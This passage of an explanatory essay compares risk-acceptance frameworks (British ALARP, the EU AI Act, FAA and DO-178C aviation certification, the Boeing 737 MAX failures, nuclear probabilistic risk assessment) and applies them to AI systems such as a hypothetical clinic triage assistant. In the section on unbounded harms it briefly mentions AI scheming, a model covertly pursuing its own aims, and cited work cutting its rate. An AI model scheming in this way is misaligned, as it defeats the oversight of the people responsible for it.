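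Staying within budget is also a lower standard than ALARP. If the assistant sends eight urgent patients home and a ten-minute change to its instructions would have prevented three of those errors, the clinics have stayed within budget but failed the legal test. For especially dangerous substances such as asbestos, HSE sets a limit and requires employers to go below it wherever reasonably practicable. An error budget could work the same way, setting a maximum while still requiring further improvement.

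### Inevitable failures can still be unacceptable

An organisation that accepts some failures might come to accept every failure it hasn't managed to prevent. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues against this. The paper is about autonomous robots that keep learning once in use, and it uses "misalignment" to mean behaviour that departs from human values.

They think full alignment is impossible, for four reasons. Nobody has clear authority to choose the values. A short list of values is vague, and a long one contains conflicts. Values change over time. Engineers may be unable to teach a machine all the background assumptions and exceptions. These reasons make it very likely that some people will object to something a robot does, but they are weaker evidence that any particular injury is unavoidable, since people who disagree about values mostly agree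 that a robot should not drop a child.

The more useful part of the argument doesn't depend on impossibility. Van Lier and colleagues dispute developers' common assumption that a system becomes more acceptable as it gets closer to full alignment. They argue that a very closely aligned system might still do something intolerable, and that taking every available precaution doesn't make the residual risk acceptable. They propose three conditions for residual risk.

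- **Limited.** There must be credible limits on the harm. Besides likelihood and severity, this depends on how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small risks add up.
- **Justified.** Somebody must be able to defend the risk publicly, including who bears it, who had the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress.
- **Modifiable.** People must be able to revise the judgement. Playground equipment that was safe when a town installed it can burn children in a hotter climate.

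Developers would introduce robots in stages, as a kind of social experiment, testing what a robot has learned in public settings before allowing it into private ones. At each stage, the developers could change course or stop.

These conditions improve on ALARP in one respect, because the British calculation adds up deaths regardless of who dies. But they contain no threshold. Two honest developers could disagree about whether a limit is "credible", and the conditions would not settle it. The British scheme is cruder, but an outsider can use its numbers to show that a company has failed to meet it.

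EU law has the same gap. Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires residual risk to be judged acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but van Lier and colleagues point out that the Act does not fully settle the principles for making that judgement. The requirement to consider overall risk is still valuable because small risks add up. If a system has 40 hazards, each with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing the same person, that person's yearly risk of death from the system is about 1 in 2,500, four times the British limit for the public.

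A provider that calls its remaining risk "acceptable" could publish its upper limit on risk, the value it places on preventing a death, and its disproportion factor. Regulators could then dispute those specific numbers.

### Risks that other people bear

The people who decide that a risk is tolerable are often not the people who could die from it. A dam endangers those who live below it, while much of the benefit goes to people further away. HSE acknowledges that people do not bear such risks voluntarily. It says society has to settle these questions through public discussion, elected institutions and the courts. In its view, experts should advise, but the final judgement belongs to those who bear the risk.

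That answer works less well for a private AI developer, because a company that adopts the British limits on its own authority skips the public process that was supposed to justify them. Even in Britain, people can vote in that process but cannot veto the result.

Limits on each person's risk provide some protection, because in ordinary circumstances no benefit to other people can justify an exception. They work only if the organisation calculates the risk for the people actually exposed. As HSE observes, the national average risk of dying while hang-gliding is meaningless, since most people never go hang-gliding. Suppose the triage assistant's errors kill one of the clinics' 50,000 patients every five years. The average risk is 1 in 250,000 a year, well below the upper limit. But if half of those deaths occur among 1,000 patients with heart disease, each of them faces a risk of 1 in 10,000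 a year, which is at the limit.

The clinics should let people choose where possible. A patient with heart disease who could always ask for a nurse would have a real say. People harmed by a system they never use, such as someone whose data an AI agent steals, can't be given that choice.

### Refusing to price a life

The £2 million in the calculation is a value for small reductions in risk. If a safeguard spares each of 10,000 people a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, it prevents one death on average, and £2 million comes to £200 per person. Many people find the figure repugnant, but it is not an offer to a particular person in exchange for their life, and it does not justify letting an identifiable patient die to save money.

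An organisation that buys one safeguard and turns down another has put some value on preventing the deaths the second would have prevented, even if it refuses to name a price. When nobody states those values, they can differ enormously, as they did in the American spending that Tengs studied.

British regulators also ignore cost in some decisions. For the more serious risks, HSE sets basic requirements that employers must meet "at all costs", even if doing so puts them out of business. Under its checklist, a cost-benefit analysis can't justify an intolerable risk, so cost matters only for risks below the upper limit.

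This answers only part of the objection. People whose risk is below the limit still die, some of them because a safeguard was rejected for costing eleven times its benefit instead of nine. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to trade a death against money will reject the middle band, but they then have to explain when spending should stop.

### When the possible harm has no upper bound

The calculation is much harder for extinction. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They argue that ALARP eases this problem because a developer may decide to deploy a model once further safeguards would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement they would bring.

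If the harm is infinite, any reduction in its likelihood has infinite value, so no cost can be disproportionate. Treating the harm as finite helps only a little. If each life is valued at £2 million, the lives of 8 billion people are worth £16 quadrillion, and a safeguard that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth £16 million. A developer required to spend up to 10 times the benefit would have to spend up to £160 million on it, even though nobody can tell a reduction that small from none. The same reasoning could also require the developer to hurry if its model had a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing some other catastrophe.

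ALARP is more helpful here as a procedure. The withdrawn HSE guidance for chemical sites summarized it as two questions for the operator: what more could it do to reduce the risk, and why hasn't it done so? A developer can answer these without knowing the probability of extinction. If it has not run its monitoring system on its most dangerous tests, and doing so would cost very little, it has no good answer to the second question.

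Feakins and colleagues want developers to use ALARP in this way within a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They complain that safety cases for frontier models mostly try to show that a finished model does nothing terrible in tests. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and tests are only one part of the argument for their safety. An AI developer would similarly record each hazard, remove it if possible, reduce it if not, and name the person who accepts the residual risk. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Someone would then have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or pay for more safeguards.

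This would make developers' reasoning easier to check, but it leaves open how much risk of catastrophe is too much. An organisation also needs an upper limit that applies whatever the benefits. The British limit for a member of the public is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and an AI system with a higher yearly chance than that of killing everyone would put every person on Earth above it. This is a very generous starting point, and a sensible limit would be far lower. HSE suggested that society might tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a major accident when it has little choice, and could reasonably demand a lower risk when it has more. The limit for AI should be much stricter because the accidents HSE had in mind would kill hundreds or thousands of people rather than everyone, and because humanity can still choose which AI systems to build.

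With such a limit, someone who puts the chance of extinction at several per cent doesn't need a cost comparison, because the limit already rules out the system. The dispute is then about the probability, for which the evidence is poor. ONR does not apply its risk-based framework to security, because an intelligent adversary plans its actions and numerical estimates capture this badly. Estimates of deliberate misuse and of scheming by models have the same problem. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of estimating the probability.

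British law puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Under the same rule, a developer that could not show its system was below the limit would have to treat it as above the limit. It would be absurd to apply this rule to every chatbot, but it is reasonable for a system with a demonstrated ability to do something very dangerous.

When a risk is above the limit, the normal response is to stop the activity. ONR considers shutting down any nuclear facility in the unacceptable band. It lets a facility keep operating only if the operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk soon and has a plan to reduce it later. It allows this partly because some facilities, such as stores of hazardous material, remain dangerous after they close. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot withdraw a model's weights (the numbers needed to run a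 copy) after publishing them, so it has to apply the limit before release.

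## How aviation matches effort to the severity of failure

Aviation regulators also apply their limits before an aircraft enters service. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. The manufacturer has to show that the more harm a failure could do, the less likely it is, but not that nothing on board will ever fail. The amount of work that goes into preventing each failure therefore depends largely on its severity rating.

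### Rating one function

Suppose a manufacturer is designing a system that lands an aircraft automatically in fog. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, tells engineers to begin with a functional hazard assessment. Early in the design, they list the ways automatic landing could fail and rate how badly each failure would affect the aircraft, the crew and everyone else.

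One function can have several ratings. If the landing system switches itself off at 10,000 feet, the pilots can fly to an airport with clear weather, so the failure might be minor. If it switches off with a warning just above the runway, the pilots have to climb away at short notice, so the failure might be major. If it steers the aircraft off the runway without warning, the failure could be catastrophic.

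Each rating sets a maximum probability for the failure and a level of rigour for any software involved. The probabilities below are the FAA's. The software levels and their objectives come from DO-178C, an industry standard that regulators accept.

| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
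| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

If a failure matters only during landing, the FAA wants the limit on its probability applied to the landing itself. The manufacturer can't lower the figure by averaging it over eight hours of cruising.

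Reliable parts alone are not enough to meet the one-in-a-billion limit. Suppose the landing system has two computers, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both computers fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, well within the limit. But if a shared fault, such as a bad power supply, disables both once in 10 million hours, the system fails a hundred times more often than the limit allows, even though the shared fault causes only 1% of each computer's failures.

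The FAA therefore doesn't let manufacturers rely on multiplying failure probabilities alone. With narrow exceptions, they must assume that any single part will fail, however reliable it is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. If they can't show that several failures are independent, those failures count as one. Although engineers can't make a part that never fails, they can meet this strict single-failure rule by changing the design.

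Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. For a hidden failure that could contribute to a disaster, the FAA accepts a design if the failure rate multiplied by the longest time the failure could stay hidden is at most 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours. For the pair to meet the one-in-a-billion limit, the main system could then fail at most once in a million hours.

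### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators derived the limit from their work on Concorde in the 1960s.

1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours.
3. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and divided the total equally among them. That gave each one a limit of one in a billion.

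The limit is less strict than it sounds. Suppose 5,000 airliners of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 450 million hours in total. A single failure at the limit would have about a 36% chance of happening at least once. If all 100 failures were at the limit, we would expect 45 disasters across the fleet. The FAA says that its figures are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculation alone does not prove a design safe if experience suggests the failure can happen. It has kept the old values because fail-safe design, engineering judgement and the numerical limits have together produced an acceptable safety record.

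The British method still has an advantage that AI developers could copy. It starts with the total risk and divides it among the parts, so someone has to state how much harm is tolerable overall before anyone argues about any one of them.

### Why software gets a level of rigour

Software flaws, unlike worn parts, don't cause failures at random, so engineers can't look up a failure rate for code, and two computers running the same code will fail together. Testing can't establish a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours either, because 95% confidence would require running 1,000 computers day and night for about 342 years without a failure.

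The FAA accepts that complex systems may be impossible to test exhaustively because nobody can identify every state they could be in. Manufacturers instead use development assurance, a planned series of steps for finding and correcting errors in the requirements, the design and the code. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous these steps must be.

Under DO-178C, developers of more critical software must be able to trace each piece of code to a requirement that explains why it is there. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, 71 compared with 69, but it requires independent checking for 30 of them, while level B requires it for 18. Testing also gets stricter from level C to level A. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways. At level A, they must also show that each condition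 within a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the landing software raises the nose only when the aircraft is below 50 feet and two height sensors agree, testers must show that changing either condition alone can change the decision.

A level describes the work people did, which is weaker evidence than a measured failure rate. Nobody has shown that level A code fails less than once in a billion hours. A team can also reason in a circle, calling its software safe enough for level A because it followed the level A process. But when a failure is too rare to measure, the realistic alternative is usually to guess its rate, and the work a level requires can find errors that a guess would not.

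AI developers have the same difficulty with rare, severe failures, so it makes sense for them to set the level of rigour by severity too. However, they could not adopt the objectives in DO-178C unchanged. The code that runs a neural network is short, and nearly every input passes through the same lines. A single patient's message could run almost every statement in the triage assistant without showing how it would handle the next message. The assistant's behaviour depends mainly on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody wrote a requirement for each one. An AI standard therefore needs objectives for the training data, the trained model and the conditions of use.

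### Safety management in operation

Certification ratings are predictions, and airlines have a second system, called a safety management system, for hazards that appear in service. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, told its member countries to require airlines to have one from January 2009. In November 2013, it combined its safety management rules in a single document, Annex 19. US airlines had until 2018 to comply with the FAA's version, and in 2024 the FAA extended the requirement to aircraft manufacturers.

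Suppose several pilots report that a worn sign at an airport nearly led them onto a runway in use.

1. **Report.** The pilots describe what happened, often through a confidential channel.
2. **Rate.** The airline's safety team places the hazard in a matrix. ICAO's sample version has five levels of likelihood, from 5 (frequent) to 1 (extremely improbable), and five of severity, from A (catastrophic) to E (negligible). The team might choose 4B, occasional and hazardous, which ICAO's sample treats as intolerable.
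3. **Act.** The airline tells crews to stop at that junction and confirm their route with the control tower, and asks the airport to replace the sign. The team then rates the remaining risk, and a manager with the authority to accept it decides whether it is low enough.
4. **Monitor.** For the next six months, the team looks for wrong turns in new reports and flight data. If they continue, the safeguard isn't working.

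Like any risk matrix, this one can rank risks in the wrong order, but monitoring gives the team a chance to notice. Monitoring has to include near misses because crashes are too rare to learn from quickly. Airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). At that rate, an airline with 200,000 flights a year would average one fatal crash every 12 to 15 years.

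### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, after two crashes of a new aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air flight crashed about 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019).

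In both accidents, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added it because the MAX handled differently from earlier 737s in some manoeuvres. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor showed that the angle of attack (the angle between the aircraft's nose and the oncoming air) was too high.

Boeing rated the ways MCAS could fail separately. It rated a loss of function as minor, and activation when it wasn't needed as major in normal flight and hazardous in more extreme conditions. The hazardous rating required a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million, but Boeing counted the 1 in 1,000 chance of the aircraft being in those conditions toward that requirement, so the system only had to meet a limit of about 1 in 10,000. The panel noted that this was not standard industry practice.

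These ratings allowed MCAS to rely on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If Boeing had rated false activation catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited the design however reliable the sensor was. Even a hazardous rating in normal flight would probably have required a second sensor, because the credit for unusual conditions would not have applied. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) argues that Boeing should have used the hazardous rating. On earlier Boeing aircraft, pilots could stop a runaway stabiliser by moving the control column, but MCAS overrode this protection.

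#### How MCAS gained authority

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres. It could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees, and only when the aircraft was accelerating unusually hard. During flight tests, Boeing found that the MAX also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. Because low-speed stalls do not involve unusual acceleration, Boeing also dropped the acceleration requirement, leaving the angle-of-attack sensor as the main trigger.

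Boeing did not update its safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk or safety analysis of MCAS after the version of its requirements that covered only high speeds. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case. A given movement of the stabiliser does have more effect at high speed, but MCAS could move the stabiliser much further at low speed.

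The ratings also depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing assumed they would respond correctly within four seconds, by which time MCAS would have moved the stabiliser only a little over one degree. A full 2.5-degree movement took about nine seconds. Boeing also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than a single one, because the crew would undo each before the next began.

According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing document recorded that a pilot's reaction slower than ten seconds had made the failure catastrophic. Boeing never gave this finding to the FAA. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

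In 2019 the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the accident pilots had not responded as Boeing had assumed. A faulty sensor also set off other warnings, so the pilots had to work out what was wrong while dealing with several alarms at once. The four-second figure came from guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support it, and in experiments, airline pilots had reacted much more slowly even to failures they expected.

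#### What the wrong rating removed

A severity rating determines how closely others examine a function, so an error in the rating affects much more than one document. Boeing told the FAA early on that MCAS would rarely activate, so MCAS received no detailed review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The FAA first kept responsibility for the safety documents covering MCAS, then delegated them to Boeing. Nobody designed tests of how pilots would cope with an MCAS failure. Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA staff who set pilot training requirements could not assess the system properly.

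Another gap came from the rules for modified aircraft, which focus on changed parts and the parts they affect. The angle-of-attack sensors had not changed since the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them, so they attracted little attention. But a false reading that had been manageable on the old aircraft could now cause MCAS to move the tail of the new one. Boeing had analysed a worse combination of sensor failures and considered it catastrophic, so after adding MCAS it did not revisit the simpler failure of one sensor.

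FAA staff involved in flight tests knew that Boeing had changed MCAS, but certification engineers told the US Department of Transportation's inspector general that they had not known, Courthouse News reported. Several of those engineers first saw a full picture of how MCAS worked in January 2019, more than two months after the Lion Air crash, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

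The wrong rating was one cause among others. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who approved work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office overseeing that Boeing organisation of about 1,500 people had a staff of 45. The review team believed more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. A later inspector general's report, summarised by AVweb, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That is more worrying, because it means the process let a dangerous design through without anyone breaking its rules.

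Monitoring in service did not prevent the second crash either, because the FAA did not act on its estimate of the risk in time. After the Lion Air accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive about how pilots should respond to a runaway stabiliser. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and did not ground it until three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

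The FAA (2021) listed reliance on a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the repaired aircraft. The new software compares both sensors. In December 2020, Congress passed a law reforming certification, and the FAA's current guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times.

AI developers could easily make Boeing's mistakes. A triage assistant that stops working is a nuisance if nurses can take over, but one that wrongly reassures patients can kill them, so clinics should rate the two failures separately. They should rate both failures again after every change, even one that seems to extend an existing power only slightly. If a rating depends on nurses catching the assistant's errors, clinics should test whether they do.

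### What AI lacks

Aircraft functions are easier to rate than most AI systems because their scope is limited. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be complicated, but it can fail only by giving a false alert, misleading information or no prediction at all. A model that answers questions about anything can fail in too many ways for such a short list.

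The flight manual also describes the conditions an aircraft must withstand, while users can type anything into a chatbot. Engineers have decades of accident records and can often compare a new part with a similar one that has flown for millions of hours. A new AI model may differ from its predecessor in ways its developer doesn't understand, so old failure rates are a weaker guide.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared five industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that all five combined estimates of probability with firm guarantees against the worst events. They argue that AI developers should do the same but currently struggle to give such guarantees, because training produces a model whose inner workings nobody designed or fully understands. They recommend research on AI systems with provable safety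 properties.

For some uses, engineers can reduce the risk without waiting for that research by putting a simple conventional program between a neural network and the aircraft's controls. The program rejects any command outside fixed limits and is small enough to develop to level A. This works when engineers can write the limits down, such as a maximum rate of descent.

Aircraft are also certified by a regulator outside the company, while many AI systems reach the public without outside certification. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that certification protects people only if the regulator has enough expert staff and the manufacturer tells it what has changed. An AI regulator would probably have more trouble getting both the staff and the information, since leading developers employ many of the people who understand the newest models.

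### Plans for certifying machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, partly to apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. The proposed rules cover AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them as a team (Level 2), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt this general framework to particular parts of aviation.

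The rules build on EASA guidance from 2024, which adapts development assurance to machine learning under the name "learning assurance". A manufacturer that wants a neural network to find the runway in a camera image would first describe the conditions in which the network must work, such as weather, time of day and runway type. It would then show that its training data cover those conditions, test the trained network on separate data, and check that the network behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer. These steps replace tracing code to requirements, which would reveal little about a network.

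The first proposal covers supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and unsupervised learning, in which a system finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA (2026) has since consulted on guidance that adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The guidance also covers Level 3, or advanced automation, where the human may be far away or absent. Nobody can then count on a pilot to react quickly, so the system itself has to deal with more of its failures.

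The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. A regulator can examine a fixed version and require a new assessment before anyone replaces it, but a system that changes between flights may no longer be the one the regulator approved. The FAA plans to proceed in small steps, starting with uses where a failure would do less harm and applying what it learns to more critical ones.

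Starting with low-risk uses limits the harm from mistakes while regulators learn how to assess these systems. But only some of that experience will carry over to higher-risk uses. After ten years of overseeing a network that suggests fuel-saving routes, regulators would have useful practice in checking data and updates, but almost no evidence about how a network would land an aircraft in a crosswind.

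## How nuclear power ranks equipment and events by risk

Nuclear engineers, like aircraft designers, have to prevent accidents so rare that their frequency can't be estimated by counting past ones. Their main tool is probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often an accident will happen by tracing the failures that lead to it and multiplying their probabilities. Regulators also use the results to rank equipment, plant changes and inspection findings by risk, so the method determines where much of the safety effort goes.

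### A small event tree

A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, so pumps must keep cooling the fuel. Suppose the pumps run on power from the grid, which fails once every ten years. The plant has two diesel generators, A and B, and either can run the pumps. Each fails to start once in 100 attempts.

An event tree begins with the initiating fault, here the power cut, and branches at each safeguard.

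| After the power cut | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A starts | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 | Fuel stays cool |
| A fails, B starts | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 | Fuel stays cool |
| A and B both fail | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 | Core damage |

Core damage means the fuel overheats badly enough to break up or melt. In this plant it should happen about once in 100,000 years.

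The 1 in 100 for each generator can come from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. A generator might fail because its starting battery is flat (4 times in 1,000), its fuel pump sticks (3 in 1,000) or the signal to start never arrives (3 in 1,000). Any one of these is enough, so engineers add the chances. Where several things must go wrong together, engineers multiply the chances. A full assessment repeats this for many initiating faults, including fires, floods and broken pipes.

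### When one fault stops both generators

Multiplying 1 in 100 by 1 in 100 is correct only if the two generators fail independently, but they may share a fuel tank, a maintenance crew or a design flaw. Suppose a tenth of each generator's failures have a common cause that stops both. Then the common cause stops both generators 1 time in 1,000, and each generator fails from separate causes 9 times in 1,000.

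Chance that both fail = 0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.00108

Core damage now happens about once in 9,250 years. That is eleven times as often as before, although neither generator has become less reliable.

The common cause also means that adding a different kind of safeguard can help far more than adding another identical generator, even if the new safeguard is less reliable. If all failures were independent, a third generator would make core damage 100 times rarer. But the common cause would stop the third generator too, so adding it reduces the frequency of core damage by only about 7%. A pump driven by the reactor's own steam that failed one time in ten would reduce the frequency tenfold, provided that it shared nothing with the generators.

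Real plants have had this problem. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the insulation around electric cables. Cables for many safety systems ran close together, so the one fire disabled many of those systems. In 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup power equipment of several reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three cores melted.

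### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. The 1975 study estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, the accident designers had focused on.

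The study's risk ranking held up better than its numerical estimate. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the leak, and part of the core melted.

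The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five cores in that time, about one in every 4,000 reactor-years. This is a rough check, because the study covered two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. The damage to the three Fukushima cores also had a common cause, so it counts as one piece of evidence.

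### Limits on changes to a plant

Since 1998, the NRC has used core damage frequency to judge many of the changes that American plants want to make.

| Increase in yearly core damage frequency | The NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the change, unless the plant's total may be well above 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
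| More than 1 in 100,000 | Normally refuses |

Suppose the operator of the plant with two generators wants to keep it running while repairing one of them for 14 days a year instead of 3. With one generator out of service, core damage is about nine times as likely, at 1 in 1,000 per year. The 11 extra days add about 2.7 in 100,000 to the yearly risk, so the NRC would normally refuse. If the plant had the steam-driven pump, the same extra days would add only 2.7 in a million, and the NRC could consider the request.

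Besides showing that the estimated increase in risk is small, the plant must keep several layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and monitor the effects of the change. It must also track the cumulative increase, because a hundred changes that each add 1 in a million would together add 1 in 10,000. An AI developer that approves each update because it is only slightly riskier than the last needs a similar running total.

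### Sorting equipment by its effect on risk

Nuclear plants traditionally applied their strictest rules to "safety-related" equipment, which they rely on in a fixed list of accidents that designers must plan for. Risk assessments showed that some of this equipment hardly affected the risk, while some equipment outside the category affected it a great deal. In 2004, the NRC adopted a voluntary rule, 10 CFR 50.69, that lets plants sort equipment by how much it affects risk as well as by whether it is safety-related.

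| | Important to risk | Unimportant to risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-related** | Existing strict requirements stay | Lighter requirements, but the plant needs reasonable confidence that the equipment will work |
| **Not safety-related** | New requirements, so that the equipment performs as the risk assessment assumes | No new requirements |

A plant cannot use the rule only to cut costs, because it also has to pay attention to equipment that the old list missed.

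Plants identify important equipment with two measures, described in industry guidance that the NRC accepts. A component is a candidate if its failures contribute more than 0.5% of core damage frequency, or if that frequency would more than double if the component were certain to fail. The second measure identifies safeguards that keep risk low by working reliably. For example, a valve that almost never sticks contributes almost nothing to today's risk, but neglecting it could be disastrous.

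The clinics could use the same test on their rule that sends every case mentioning chest pain to a human. They should ask how many more heart attacks the triage assistant would miss without the rule, because a list of past failures gives no reason to spend anything on maintaining a rule that has never failed.

Lighter requirements bring back the problem of common causes. If a plant spends less on maintaining 500 low-ranked valves, all of them may become less reliable at the same time. The rule therefore requires the plant to show that any overall increase in risk is small. Plants typically test this by assuming that the low-ranked equipment fails several times as often as before.

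### Grading inspection findings

Since 2000, the NRC has colour-coded the problems its inspectors find. For faults in reactor equipment, the colour depends mainly on how much the fault raised core damage frequency.

| Colour | Increase in yearly core damage frequency | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in a million | The plant fixes it under normal inspection |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection of the cause |
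| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader inspection, with more senior NRC attention |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | The most extensive inspection, and possibly an order to shut down |

Suppose inspectors discover that generator A had been broken for 30 days, unnoticed. The plant in the example would have run at nine times its normal risk for that month, which adds about 7 in 100,000 to the yearly figure and makes the finding yellow. At a plant with the steam-driven pump, the same failure would be a white finding. The NRC thus gives more attention to the plant where the same mistake was more dangerous.

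But assessors can rank only the faults they have thought of. In 2001, the NRC was worried about cracks in the nozzles on reactor lids and wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to inspect its lid by the end of December. The owner wanted to wait for a planned shutdown. NRC staff agreed to a delay until mid-February, relying partly on a risk estimate. Workers then found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick was still holding back the pressure. The NRC graded the problem red, but its earlier estimate had covered cracked nozzles and left out acid eating through the lid.

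### The American proposal on radiation doses

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite much of its rulebook. The order specifically calls for revising the inspection programme that produces the colours, to reduce unnecessary burdens. It also asks for thresholds that keep safety assessments focused on realistic risks. These could affect the limits on plant changes and the sorting of equipment, though the order does not single out either.

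Trump also told the NRC to reconsider the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), and in July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping that duty. American law separately limits doses to 50 millisieverts (mSv) a year for a worker and 1 mSv for a member of the public. ALARA requires plants to go below those limits where they reasonably can.

Much of the dispute is about very small doses. Regulators generally assume that each extra sievert (1,000 mSv) adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer, and that small doses add proportionally small risks, an assumption called the linear no-threshold model. Supporters of the change point out that the effects of small doses are very hard to detect, so plants may be spending heavily to prevent harm that nobody can measure, when that money could reduce larger and better-established risks.

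Critics reply that an effect can be real and still hard to detect. In a 2023 *BMJ* study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, Richardson and colleagues found that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, even among workers with cumulative doses below 100 milligray (roughly 100 mSv for this kind of radiation).

The fixed limit alone also allows a lot of risk. Under the linear model, each year at 50 mSv would add about 1 in 400 to a worker's chance of fatal cancer. That is two and a half times the risk at which British regulators call a job unacceptable. Most workers receive far less, partly because of ALARA. The complaint about trivial doses is a good argument for setting a level below which plants no longer have to reduce doses, but a weaker one for removing that duty for every dose up to the limit.

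### The British case against excessive caution

A British taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton proposed something close to such a stopping level. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) argued that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, partly because of excessive risk aversion. Fingleton blamed a system that "punishes failure but cannot reward success". An inspector may lose their career for approving a dangerous design but faces no penalty for demanding a useless filter.

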